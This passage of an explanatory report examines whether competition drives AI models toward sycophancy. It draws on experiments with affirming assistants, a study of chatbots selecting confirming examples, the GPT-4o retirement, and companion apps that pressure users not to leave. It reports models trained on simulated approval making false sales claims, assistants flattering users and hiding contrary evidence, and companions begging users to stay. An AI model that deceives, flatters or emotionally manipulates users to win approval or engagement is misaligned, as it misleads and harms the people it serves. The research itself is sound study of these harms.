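| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows. In one sales pitch, a trained model claimed a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Populist language also increased in the election statements, and encouragement of harmful behaviour increased in the social media posts.

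Most messages contained no detected falsehood even after training, and some of the increases involved only a few messages. Misleading sales pitches from Qwen, for example, rose from about 9 to 13 in 1,024, and its sales barely increased. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, which shows that a model can gain approval without deceiving more.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased. On average, however, election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

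El and Zou checked the simulated audience's preferences against those of real people in one case, and the two were similar. People who were shown pairs of product descriptions chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated figure. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing, but it doesn't show whether people would still prefer them after learning that some were false.

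The simulated customers never learn whether the seller told the truth, because they choose once, without receiving the watch case or reading other buyers' reviews. Real customers could return the case and avoid the seller. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper model, this kind of later evidence gives newspapers a reason to be honest. The simulation therefore most resembles markets in which people seldom learn whether what they heard was true.

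## Do users want flattery? Experiments and measurements of current models

OpenAI's test users and Arena's voters preferred some models to others, but those models differed in many ways besides flattery. Experiments can keep the model the same and vary only how much it agrees with people. Two research teams have done this and reached conclusions that look almost opposite. In one set of experiments, people preferred an assistant that made them less willing to apologise after a quarrel. In the other, an ordinary assistant flattered people but still moved them away from what they were first inclined to do, and a more flattering version was slightly less popular.

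### Quarrels with other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models side with the user. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The top comment on every post said the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Another test used more than 6,000 statements about doubtful conduct, such as deception or irresponsible behaviour. When the models took a clear position on the conduct, they endorsed it 47% of the time. The version published in *Science* under the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports that overall the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did.

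The scoring limits what these figures can show. On the forum posts, each model had to give a bare verdict, and the forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, so a model answering at random would also have cleared about half of them. The 51% shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but it can't separate flattery from poor judgement. For requests for general advice, GPT-4o sorted the answers, and Cheng and colleagues counted only those that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done, which left 885 of 3,027 answers for the median model. They found the same pattern when they also counted the other answers in various ways.

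They then ran two experiments on how people react. In one, 804 people imagined they had written a forum post, then read an AI answer saying they were in the right or in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half of them talked to a version instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable and justified, and the other half to a version instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

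People who discussed their own conflict with the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who used the disapproving version. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, making amends or changing their behaviour. In the imagined disputes, willingness was 28% lower. The affirming version mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason.

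Users of the affirming version still liked it better. In the experiment on real conflicts, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The two groups were about equally likely to describe their version as objective or fair. Many users of the affirming version therefore seem not to have noticed that it was taking their side.

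#### Can a friendly tone replace agreement?

In the experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the answers, making some read like a message from a close friend and others more machine-like. The friendly tone did not change how far people thought they were in the right, but it did raise their trust in the assistant's moral character. When the tone was friendly, agreement added less to that trust and to people's wish to return. These effects were modest, but they suggest that making a candid assistant warmer could help a company win back some of the users it loses when the assistant disagrees with them.

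#### A harsh comparison

The main weakness of these experiments is that Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive assistant with one that condemned users whatever they had done. A company that wanted to be honest would not sell such an assistant. The difference between the two groups combines the effect of support with the effect of reproach, and because every participant received an AI answer, the experiments can't show which effect was larger.

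Ibrahim and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later made a fairer comparison. They had 1,099 people use either an affirming or an impartial assistant to consider conflicts with another person. After one conversation, users of the affirming assistant blamed the other person no more than users of the impartial one did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The earlier experiments measured readiness to apologise instead, so both results could be right. But the later result suggests that the disapproving assistant caused much of the difference in the earlier experiments.

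### Economic choices

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann tested AI advice on 30 decisions that economists often study, such as how much to save, how to invest and how much tax someone owes. They took the list from an earlier project so that they could not pick tasks to suit a conclusion. About 1,500 Americans each completed ten of the tasks.

In one task, a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent doubles but has a 10% chance of being lost. The participant first says whether she leans towards sending a little or a lot. She then either decides at once or chats with an assistant for about three minutes before deciding. The ordinary version of the assistant imitated consumer products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help the user feel confident in her leaning and her reasons for it. Every participant did some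 tasks alone and some with each version.

Among people who decided alone, those who had leaned towards a high choice ended up about one standard deviation above those who had leaned towards a low one. Chatting with the ordinary assistant narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, including moral ones. In tasks with a correct answer, people who chatted with it also made smaller errors.

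This happened even though 62% of the ordinary assistant's arguments supported the user's leaning. The other 38% may have had more influence, because people have usually already thought of the reasons for what they want to do. Users may also have expected some flattery and discounted it.

With the more sycophantic version, supporting arguments rose to 77% and the narrowing almost disappeared. The extra flattery therefore removed most of the benefit of the advice, but it did not push people beyond where they would have ended up alone. It left them more confident than the ordinary version did and probably corrected fewer of their errors.

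These results surprised specialists. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 85% correctly predicted that the ordinary assistant would be sycophantic, but 82% expected it to push people further towards their initial leanings. Only six of the 249 predicted both that the ordinary assistant would narrow the gap and that sycophancy would work against this.

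A narrower gap is not always an improvement, because someone with good reasons to be generous gains nothing by becoming less generous. Where there was no correct answer, the main evidence that the advice helped is that people felt more certain of their choice, but the more sycophantic version also made people more certain.

#### A slight dislike of extra flattery

After each chat, participants chose whether a later chat should use the same chatbot or a different one. For one participant in a hundred, one of these choices took effect. On average, people kept the same chatbot 65% of the time. They kept the more sycophantic version 1.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rated the sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

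People kept GPT-5.2 more often than the older GPT-4o, by over 5 percentage points. A company trying to win these users would have gained far more from a better model than from making its model more or less flattering.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams used the word "sycophantic" for different assistants. The affirming assistant in the quarrel experiments endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so its closest match in the economic experiment is the ordinary assistant. Cheng and colleagues compared the affirming assistant with one that always disapproved, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the ordinary assistant with no advice. The same assistant could well inform users better than having no adviser and also soothe them more than a harsh adviser would.

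The subject of the advice matters too. An assistant can supply facts and calculations about savings or taxes, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account, so it has less to add. The user also has more to lose from hearing that she was wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann's moral tasks don't show how much this matters, because sharing $3 with a stranger is unlikely to affect someone's self-image as much as a dispute with a sister. They acknowledge that flattery may do more harm where people's identity is at stake.

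The measures of demand also differ. Participants in the quarrel experiments interacted with one assistant and said how likely they were to use it again, an answer that had no consequences for them. Participants in the economic experiment interacted with several chatbots and made a choice that had a 1% chance of affecting a single chat of a few minutes. An actual choice is usually better evidence than a stated intention, but this one was still very different from choosing an assistant to use for a year.

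People may also behave more sensibly in an experiment than at home. Conlon and Schwardmann paid a bonus to the half of participants with the most engaged and on-topic conversations. Someone seeking reassurance at home has no such reason to weigh the arguments. But people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than occasional users did, which counts against the idea that heavy users are the easiest to mislead.

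### Three weeks of agreement

Both teams studied conversations that lasted minutes. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study, long enough to look for effects that build up over time. They had participants discuss topics on which agreement might be harmful, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

Users of the affirming assistant felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to close friends and family.

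Their lower satisfaction with their social lives seems to have come from this comparison. On average, users of the impartial assistant felt better understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for users of the affirming one. Statistically, this smaller difference accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The affirming assistant did not make people spend less time with others, become surer of their views, or become less willing to admit that they might be wrong.

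Participants in this study came to see their friends and relatives as less understanding, compared with an assistant that always seemed to understand them. Their beliefs did not measurably harden, which is the harm most researchers fear. This effect on how they saw other people was small, and three weeks is too short to show whether it would grow or fade. It would also be hard for a market to correct, since a user who finds her friends disappointing has no obvious reason to blame her assistant.

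#### Enjoyment or trust again

These experiments give mixed evidence on the two newspaper models. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between three styles, those who picked the affirming assistant tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. This fits Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, in which readers enjoy agreement. In the quarrel experiments, however, people also rated the affirming answers as better and trusted the assistant more, as readers do in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model.

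Both motives therefore seem to matter, as they did in Chopra and colleagues' newsletter experiments. So better information about accuracy would probably remove only part of the affirming assistant's appeal.

### Misled without wanting agreement

Sycophancy can also mislead someone who isn't seeking agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this with a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Given 2-4-6 as the first example, many people guess that the numbers must rise by two, but in this version they only have to be even.

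An example with invented numbers shows how an agreeable assistant misleads a careful reasoner. Suppose 100 sets of numbers fit the true rule, "even numbers", and 10 of them also rise by two. A user thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers" or "even numbers rising by two". When she mentions the second idea, the assistant obliges by giving her 8-10-12, one of the 10 sets that fit it.

If she believes the assistant picked at random from all the sets the true rule allows, she will reason that 8-10-12 had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. Her confidence in the narrow rule should therefore rise from 50% to 10/11, or 91%, and a second example of the same kind would raise it to 99%. If the assistant had really picked at random from the 100 sets the broad rule allows, there was a 90% chance that its first example would have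 shown her that the narrow rule was wrong.

Her arithmetic is correct and she wants only the truth, but she mistakenly treats the example as independent evidence when the assistant chose it to suit her guess. Batista and Griffiths prove that when people state each guess with a probability equal to their belief in it, such examples leave the average belief unchanged. Here, half the users would suggest the narrow rule and half the broad one. An agreeable assistant would make individual users more confident, but average confidence in the narrow rule would stay at 50%, so users as a whole would be no closer to the truth. Examples picked at random would cut that average to 9%.

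#### Testing the idea

Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play three rounds of the game with different versions of GPT-5.1. In each round, players saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for four versions.

| How the assistant chose examples | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
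| To break the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The standard model, which had no instructions on how to choose examples, had almost the same effect as the version instructed to confirm the player's guess. Players who used the standard model found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, and they became more confident while failing to find it.

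The puzzle was abstract and took about five minutes, so the results may not generalize well to strongly held political or personal beliefs. More players dropped out before the final confidence rating when the examples were random, which makes that comparison less reliable. The standard model may also have chosen examples that fit each guess because it treated the guess as a request for help in checking it, so the behaviour may not come from training on users' approval.

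#### Praise or selection?

A fifth version praised players enthusiastically but had no instructions on which examples to choose. Of its players, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the standard model. The harm seems to have come from the choice of examples and not from the praise. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of how an assistant affected people's choices, and flattering language was the weakest.

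This matters for competition because users notice praise more easily than a one-sided selection of evidence. ChatGPT's users could see in April 2025 that it was calling them geniuses, but the café owner doesn't know which arguments her assistant left out. A company could remove the compliments, satisfy the people who complain about them, and keep supplying mostly the evidence its users want.

It also helps explain why the assistant harmed users in the puzzle but helped them somewhat in the economic tasks. In the economic tasks, more than a third of its arguments went against the user, enough to show users things they had missed. In the puzzle, the standard model apparently gave few examples that could have proved the player wrong.

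### Is there a level of agreement that users like best?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that assistants may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of agreement they like best. If so, companies would have no reason to add or remove flattery, because either change would make users like the assistant less.

If the hypothesis is right, users' approval should fall when an assistant becomes either more or less agreeable than today's assistants. No study has varied agreeableness step by step in one setting, but three studies together cover much of the range.

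| Study | Less agreeable assistant | More agreeable assistant | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user's conduct | About as affirming as commercial models | More agreeable (13% more likely to return) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Impartial, or questions the user | Affirms the user's views | More agreeable (54.6% of choices among three) |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Typical of commercial models | Builds confidence in the user's leaning | Less agreeable (by 1.5 points) |

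These results are consistent with users liking assistants best at about the current level of agreeableness, since people preferred ordinary agreement to disapproval and did not want more of it. But the only evidence that users like an assistant less when it is more agreeable than that comes from economic tasks, where flattery replaces useful information. Neither study of personal matters tested an assistant more agreeable than its affirming version, so for a quarrel or a break-up, users might prefer one much more agreeable than current assistants. Conlon and Schwardmann tested nothing less agreeable than an ordinary assistant, so for practical tasks, users might prefer a franker one.

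Even if the peak is real, going past it loses very few users. The more sycophantic version raised the assistant's tendency to favour arguments on the user's side from 29 to 59 percentage points, but the share of people who kept it fell by only 1.5 points. A company might never notice a loss that small, because users come and go for many other reasons. OpenAI's A/B test in 2025 was even misleading, since users in the test favoured a version that others soon found unbearable.

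An average peak also hides the large minority in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment who preferred an assistant that did not affirm their views.

Even at the bliss point, assistants may be more sycophantic than is good for users, as in the earlier example of delayed harm. The economic experiment gives some reason to think less sycophancy would help, because the assistant moved people further from their initial leanings in tasks where its first reply was less supportive. Nobody has shown that users of a franker assistant would both make better decisions and choose to keep using it.

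### What companies supply

To see whether their ordinary assistant was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI. Each of the 30 tasks had two messages, one leaning each way. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply. Its ratings in the main experiment had agreed well with those of human raters who checked a sample.

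All 54 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. All of them also agreed with and flattered users on average, so on these questions the companies differ only in how much their models flatter users. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Any of these companies could therefore make its assistant much more flattering by adding a single sentence to its instructions.

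The scan also shows little sign that companies are competing to make models ever more flattering. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the rise since 2024 has been small enough to be chance. At that rate, the average model would take about ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic version. This is evidence against the idea that competition steadily increases flattery, but not against a pandering equilibrium, in which companies have already reached the level of flattery that wins the most users and stay there.

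#### Are companies becoming more alike?

The average could stay flat while some companies' models become franker and others more flattering, so a flat average does not show that companies are converging. A test of convergence would have to measure the gaps between rival models released at about the same time, each year.

The scoring method also makes the models look more alike than they are. In about a quarter of cases, the rating model found no arguments on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann counted these replies as evenly balanced, which moves every model's score towards 50%. They also gave all the models the same system prompt, which makes the comparison fair but removes the instructions that companies use to give their products a personality. Products could therefore differ more in warmth and flattery than the models behind them. The scan covered only the first reply to each message,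 so it would miss an assistant that starts out balanced but gives way when the user insists.

A broader comparison suggests that models differ more in how well they avoid harmful behaviour than in how well they help users. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in more than 48,000 simulated conversations and used an AI judge to score behaviour that helps or harms users. The best and worst models were 15.9 points apart on helpful behaviour and 38.6 points apart on avoiding harmful behaviour. Models were commonly strong at emotional support and weak at supporting users' own learning and independence.

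One possible reason is that most people can tell whether an assistant is supportive but are less likely to notice whether it is making them more dependent. Companies would then lose customers if they fell far behind on support, but could differ widely in how much dependence they encourage without losing customers over it. The benchmark can't confirm this explanation, because it covers many kinds of behaviour besides flattery and does not measure what users notice. The judge matched the majority of human experts in 83% of the cases they reviewed, but the ranking of the models changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each kind of behaviour.

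## Attached users: the withdrawal of GPT-4o and companion apps

The people in these experiments had used an assistant for minutes or weeks, and most had mild preferences. Some users become far more attached. OpenAI learned how strongly they felt in August 2025, when it withdrew GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update it had rolled back that April.

### From removal to retirement

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. Users could no longer select the old model. Many protested on X under #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, as Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports.

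Users who got GPT-4o back sometimes received replies from a different model. In late September, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI then gave users more ways to change the newer models' manner. It added Professional, Candid and Quirky styles with GPT-5.1 in November and controls for warmth and enthusiasm on December 19, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

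On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that its newer models had the warmth and creative support people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). It did not give the absolute number of users.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in eight paid, as the Ipsos survey implies for the United States, 0.1% of all users would be 0.8% of those who had the choice. Others may have stopped using GPT-4o because ChatGPT kept switching them to another model in emotional conversations. The share is still small, but if 300 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would be 300,000 people.

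### What users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user who had named the assistant wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used an AI model to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent. A post could count under two headings.

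*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which discusses the protest as background to its tests of the models, suggests that the protest was grief over a lost attachment and not a rational judgement about capability. The posts only partly support this, since some people had lost a working routine and others objected mainly to how OpenAI had made the change. Lai found that posts complaining about a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about rights (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. A company could avoid some of that anger by giving notice and keeping the old model available for a while.

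The posts also don't show whether users missed the flattery. Users praised GPT-4o for sounding natural, understanding context and showing empathy, so a warm but candid successor might have kept some of them.

Very few protesters talked about leaving. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, and Lai also found few stories of moving to a rival. According to Lai, people who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o could not take it to another company, so they could only press OpenAI to bring it back. This looks like niche capture, but people who had quietly switched to Claude were unlikely to post under a hashtag for keeping GPT-4o.

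### Can a small group steer ChatGPT?

Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, about one for every 80,000 people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Yet OpenAI restored GPT-4o almost immediately, and it says that feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", its paying customers, directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI offered those models to everyone, so a small group influenced the personality of an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people who had not protested.

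The protesters may have succeeded because OpenAI could not tell how many people agreed with them. GPT-4o had been the default, so OpenAI could infer little from its heavy use before August about who preferred it. Some protesters were also paying customers, and restoring an existing model was a quick concession. By January, OpenAI had months of data on how many people chose GPT-4o when they could. Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

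So the protesters changed the product's general direction but could not keep the model they wanted. Even the changes they won in particular models were short-lived. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

It is hard to say how much the protest contributed to the later warmth, since the "Code Orange" memo shows that OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make ChatGPT more appealing. OpenAI continued in the same direction after GPT-4o was gone, making its default model, by then GPT-5.5 Instant, more conversational in June 2026, according to *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (Mirchandani, 2026).

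*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covers the first reactions to the switch, raises the longer-term worry that companies may keep a model running longer than is technically sensible because people are attached to it. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for six extra months. A company that earned more of its money from attached users might have kept it for much longer.

### One company, many personalities

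By September 2026, ChatGPT users could choose between a default style and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Separate settings, described in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, let them ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists.

If tastes are evenly spread along the line in the spatial model and a company offers a single assistant at 0.5, users are on average 0.25 away from what they want. A menu with settings at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 cuts that distance to about 0.08. It also makes it harder for rivals to win users. A small company could have attracted users near 0 with a blunt assistant, but those users can now keep their current assistant and change a setting.

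A menu helps only people who choose well. The table extends the earlier example of delayed harm to two users, using the same invented formula for true value. Both would do best with a sycophancy level of 0.2, which has a true value of 0.02. One knows this, but the other overrates flattery so much that she would pick a level of 1.

| User | True value with a single default of 0.6 | Her choice from a menu | True value with the menu |
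|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what is good for her | −0.06 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Overrates flattery | −0.06 | 1.0 | −0.30 |

The menu makes the well-informed user better off by 0.08 and the other user worse off by 0.24, so it helps users on average only if more than three quarters of them are well informed. A single default denies constant praise to the woman who wants it, which disappoints her but also protects her.

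OpenAI's menu is less risky than this example because its settings mostly change tone. Turning warmth down should leave an answer just as complete. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user asks if she is overthinking it when someone read her message an hour ago and hasn't replied. The Friendly and Candid versions both answer "Probably", then reassure her in different words. No setting directly controls how much the model agrees with the user. Candid comes closest, since OpenAI describes it as pointing out risks and gaps, but the people who most need that criticism may be the least likely to select it.

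OpenAI says that saved memories and instructions can override a user's chosen style, so someone who picks Candid but once asked ChatGPT to be gentle may get a softer answer than she expects.

#### When one personality affects the others

The spatial model treats each personality on a menu as a separate product. In practice, the personalities may share one underlying AI model, so training one can change the others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. While training a "Nerdy" personality, the company unknowingly gave high scores to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins.

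The habit spread to other personalities. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Responses containing the habit had also ended up in later training data. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but the next model, GPT-5.5, had the habit without ever offering that personality.

If praise can spread in the same way, rewarding a friendly personality for praising its users could also make the default personality more flattering, even if no one asked for that and the default's users never chose a friendlier setting. The goblin case shows that such a transfer is possible, but not that it has happened with flattery. A company would also have more reason to watch for flattery than for goblins.

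### Memory and the cost of leaving

An assistant that remembers its users can give better answers. If the café owner has told it about her savings, her rent and her quarrel with a supplier, she would have to spend time explaining them again to a rival assistant. Economists call this a switching cost.

Suppose she would pay $30 to avoid the effort of starting again and expects to use an assistant for another year. That is $2.50 a month, so she would not switch to a candid rival whose advice is worth $2 a month more to her, even if she could judge that advice perfectly. Her current company can therefore be somewhat worse than its rivals, or more flattering than she would like, without losing her. But a company has to win users before it can benefit from this, so switching costs can also make competition for new users fiercer.

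Wu cites research on other online services that supports both parts of this argument. Switching costs varied widely among online brokers, which suggests that these costs depend partly on what a company does. And customers who can't take their data with them have less bargaining power when prices or services change. If the café owner could move her history to a rival in a few minutes, most of the $30 would disappear.

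Memory seems to matter less for emotional attachment. The GPT-4o protesters were still customers of the same company, yet they said the new model felt like a different person. Only 11% of the posts giving a reason mentioned personal support or a shared history with the model. An experiment by Kirk and colleagues, discussed below, also found that giving an assistant access to earlier conversations had little effect on how much people liked it or how attached they became. Copying a user's data to a rival would make it easier in practice to leave, but a user attached to a model's manner would also need the rival to reproduce that manner.

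That can be difficult when one company controls the model. Other firms can build products on OpenAI's models, and in 2026 they could still pay to use the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. But Wu notes that OpenAI offered no fixed copy of the later version, which many ChatGPT users had known. A competitor that wanted to serve the people OpenAI was abandoning could therefore offer them only an older version of the assistant they missed.

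### Companion apps

Companion apps are the clearest candidates for niche capture because they sell a relationship. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI offers millions of characters, many created by users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes an industry that earns money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which tend to grow with the time people spend. It reports that many of the apps have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms but lose many users in the long run.

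#### What the apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each app. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked whether the companion's reply to the goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

Five apps did this in 374 of 1,000 tests. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, never did. This suggests that companies can avoid such replies, but it doesn't prove that the other five companies intended them. A role-playing character might beg a user to stay because that suits the character.

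The researchers then tested how well the replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows results from both experiments.

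| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user didn't answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

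Every form of pressure made people stay longer. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people kept typing after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain the longer stays. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave, and that many had stayed to be polite.

The hint kept people longest and did not measurably increase their intention to quit, whereas users reacted badly to replies they found needy or controlling. Competition might therefore drive out the crudest tactics but leave the hint in place.

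These results measure how long users stay at the end of a conversation, not whether they keep using the app for months. An app can keep a user chatting for another minute and a half and still lose her a month later. Between 12% and 23% of the real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined contained a goodbye, though the share was higher in long ones.

#### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by a team that includes the same three researchers, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. It also found similar reports in app reviews. In the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Schoenberger quotes a marketing professor who calls the study the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief".

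Longer studies have found less benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had become more habit-forming than the companion, which is evidence against the idea that companions are unusually addictive for most people.

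People who choose to use a companion app may react differently from people assigned one in a study. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app intensively tended to keep doing so. Those who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The links were weak and could run in either direction, since someone already unhappy or alone may turn to the app for company.

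#### Wanting more and liking it less

The best evidence on how attachment develops comes from a four-week experiment with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of one open model to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted eager for a relationship. Participants talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

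At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warmer versions and came to like the colder ones more. But users of the warmer versions stayed attached to them. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health had not improved compared with that of users of the colder versions.

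Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that this happened to one extra person for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. About twice as many participants, 45%, came to both like and want the AI more, as one would expect if the product suited them.

People were most attracted to a moderately relationship-seeking version and reacted against the most extreme one. Typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that moderate level. In Kirk and colleagues' tests of 100 models, relationship-seeking behaviour rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann found little change in flattery, so companies may be making assistants friendlier without making them much more sycophantic. Attachment therefore isn't confined to companion apps. Among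 participants who had already used AI for company or emotional support, 68% had used general-purpose assistants and only 5% had used dedicated companions.

### Capture or a minority taste?

A user who ignores every rival may have found the companion that suits her best. If she would still choose it after giving the others a fair trial, the company is serving a minority taste, however odd it looks to others. She is captured if she stays but would prefer a rival after trying it, or would be happier with no companion.

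A company could begin to tell the difference by raising the price for a random sample of subscribers, say from $10 to $12. If 30% of them cancel, revenue per original subscriber falls to $8.40, and the company has good reason to keep its customers happy. If only 5% cancel, revenue rises to $11.40. The second result would show that these subscribers hardly respond to price, but customers who love an excellent product would behave the same way.

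To learn why attached users stay, researchers could pay some of them to give up their companion for a month and use a rival that has their saved history. Users with an unusual taste that the companion suits should mostly go back. If many prefer to remain with the rival, the effort of switching had been holding them. If many want neither app and report feeling better, habit or attachment had kept them using something that did them little good. Tracking how much users liked the companion in the months before the experiment would also help, since capture is more likely where use holds steady while enjoyment falls.

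By this test, GPT-4o's last users were clearly attached, but OpenAI did not exploit them. A company pursuing niche capture would have kept the model and charged more for it. The retirement was also close to the trial separation just described. OpenAI could tell from its records how many of the remaining users cancelled their subscriptions and how many settled for a newer model, and surveys could show how those people felt a few months later.

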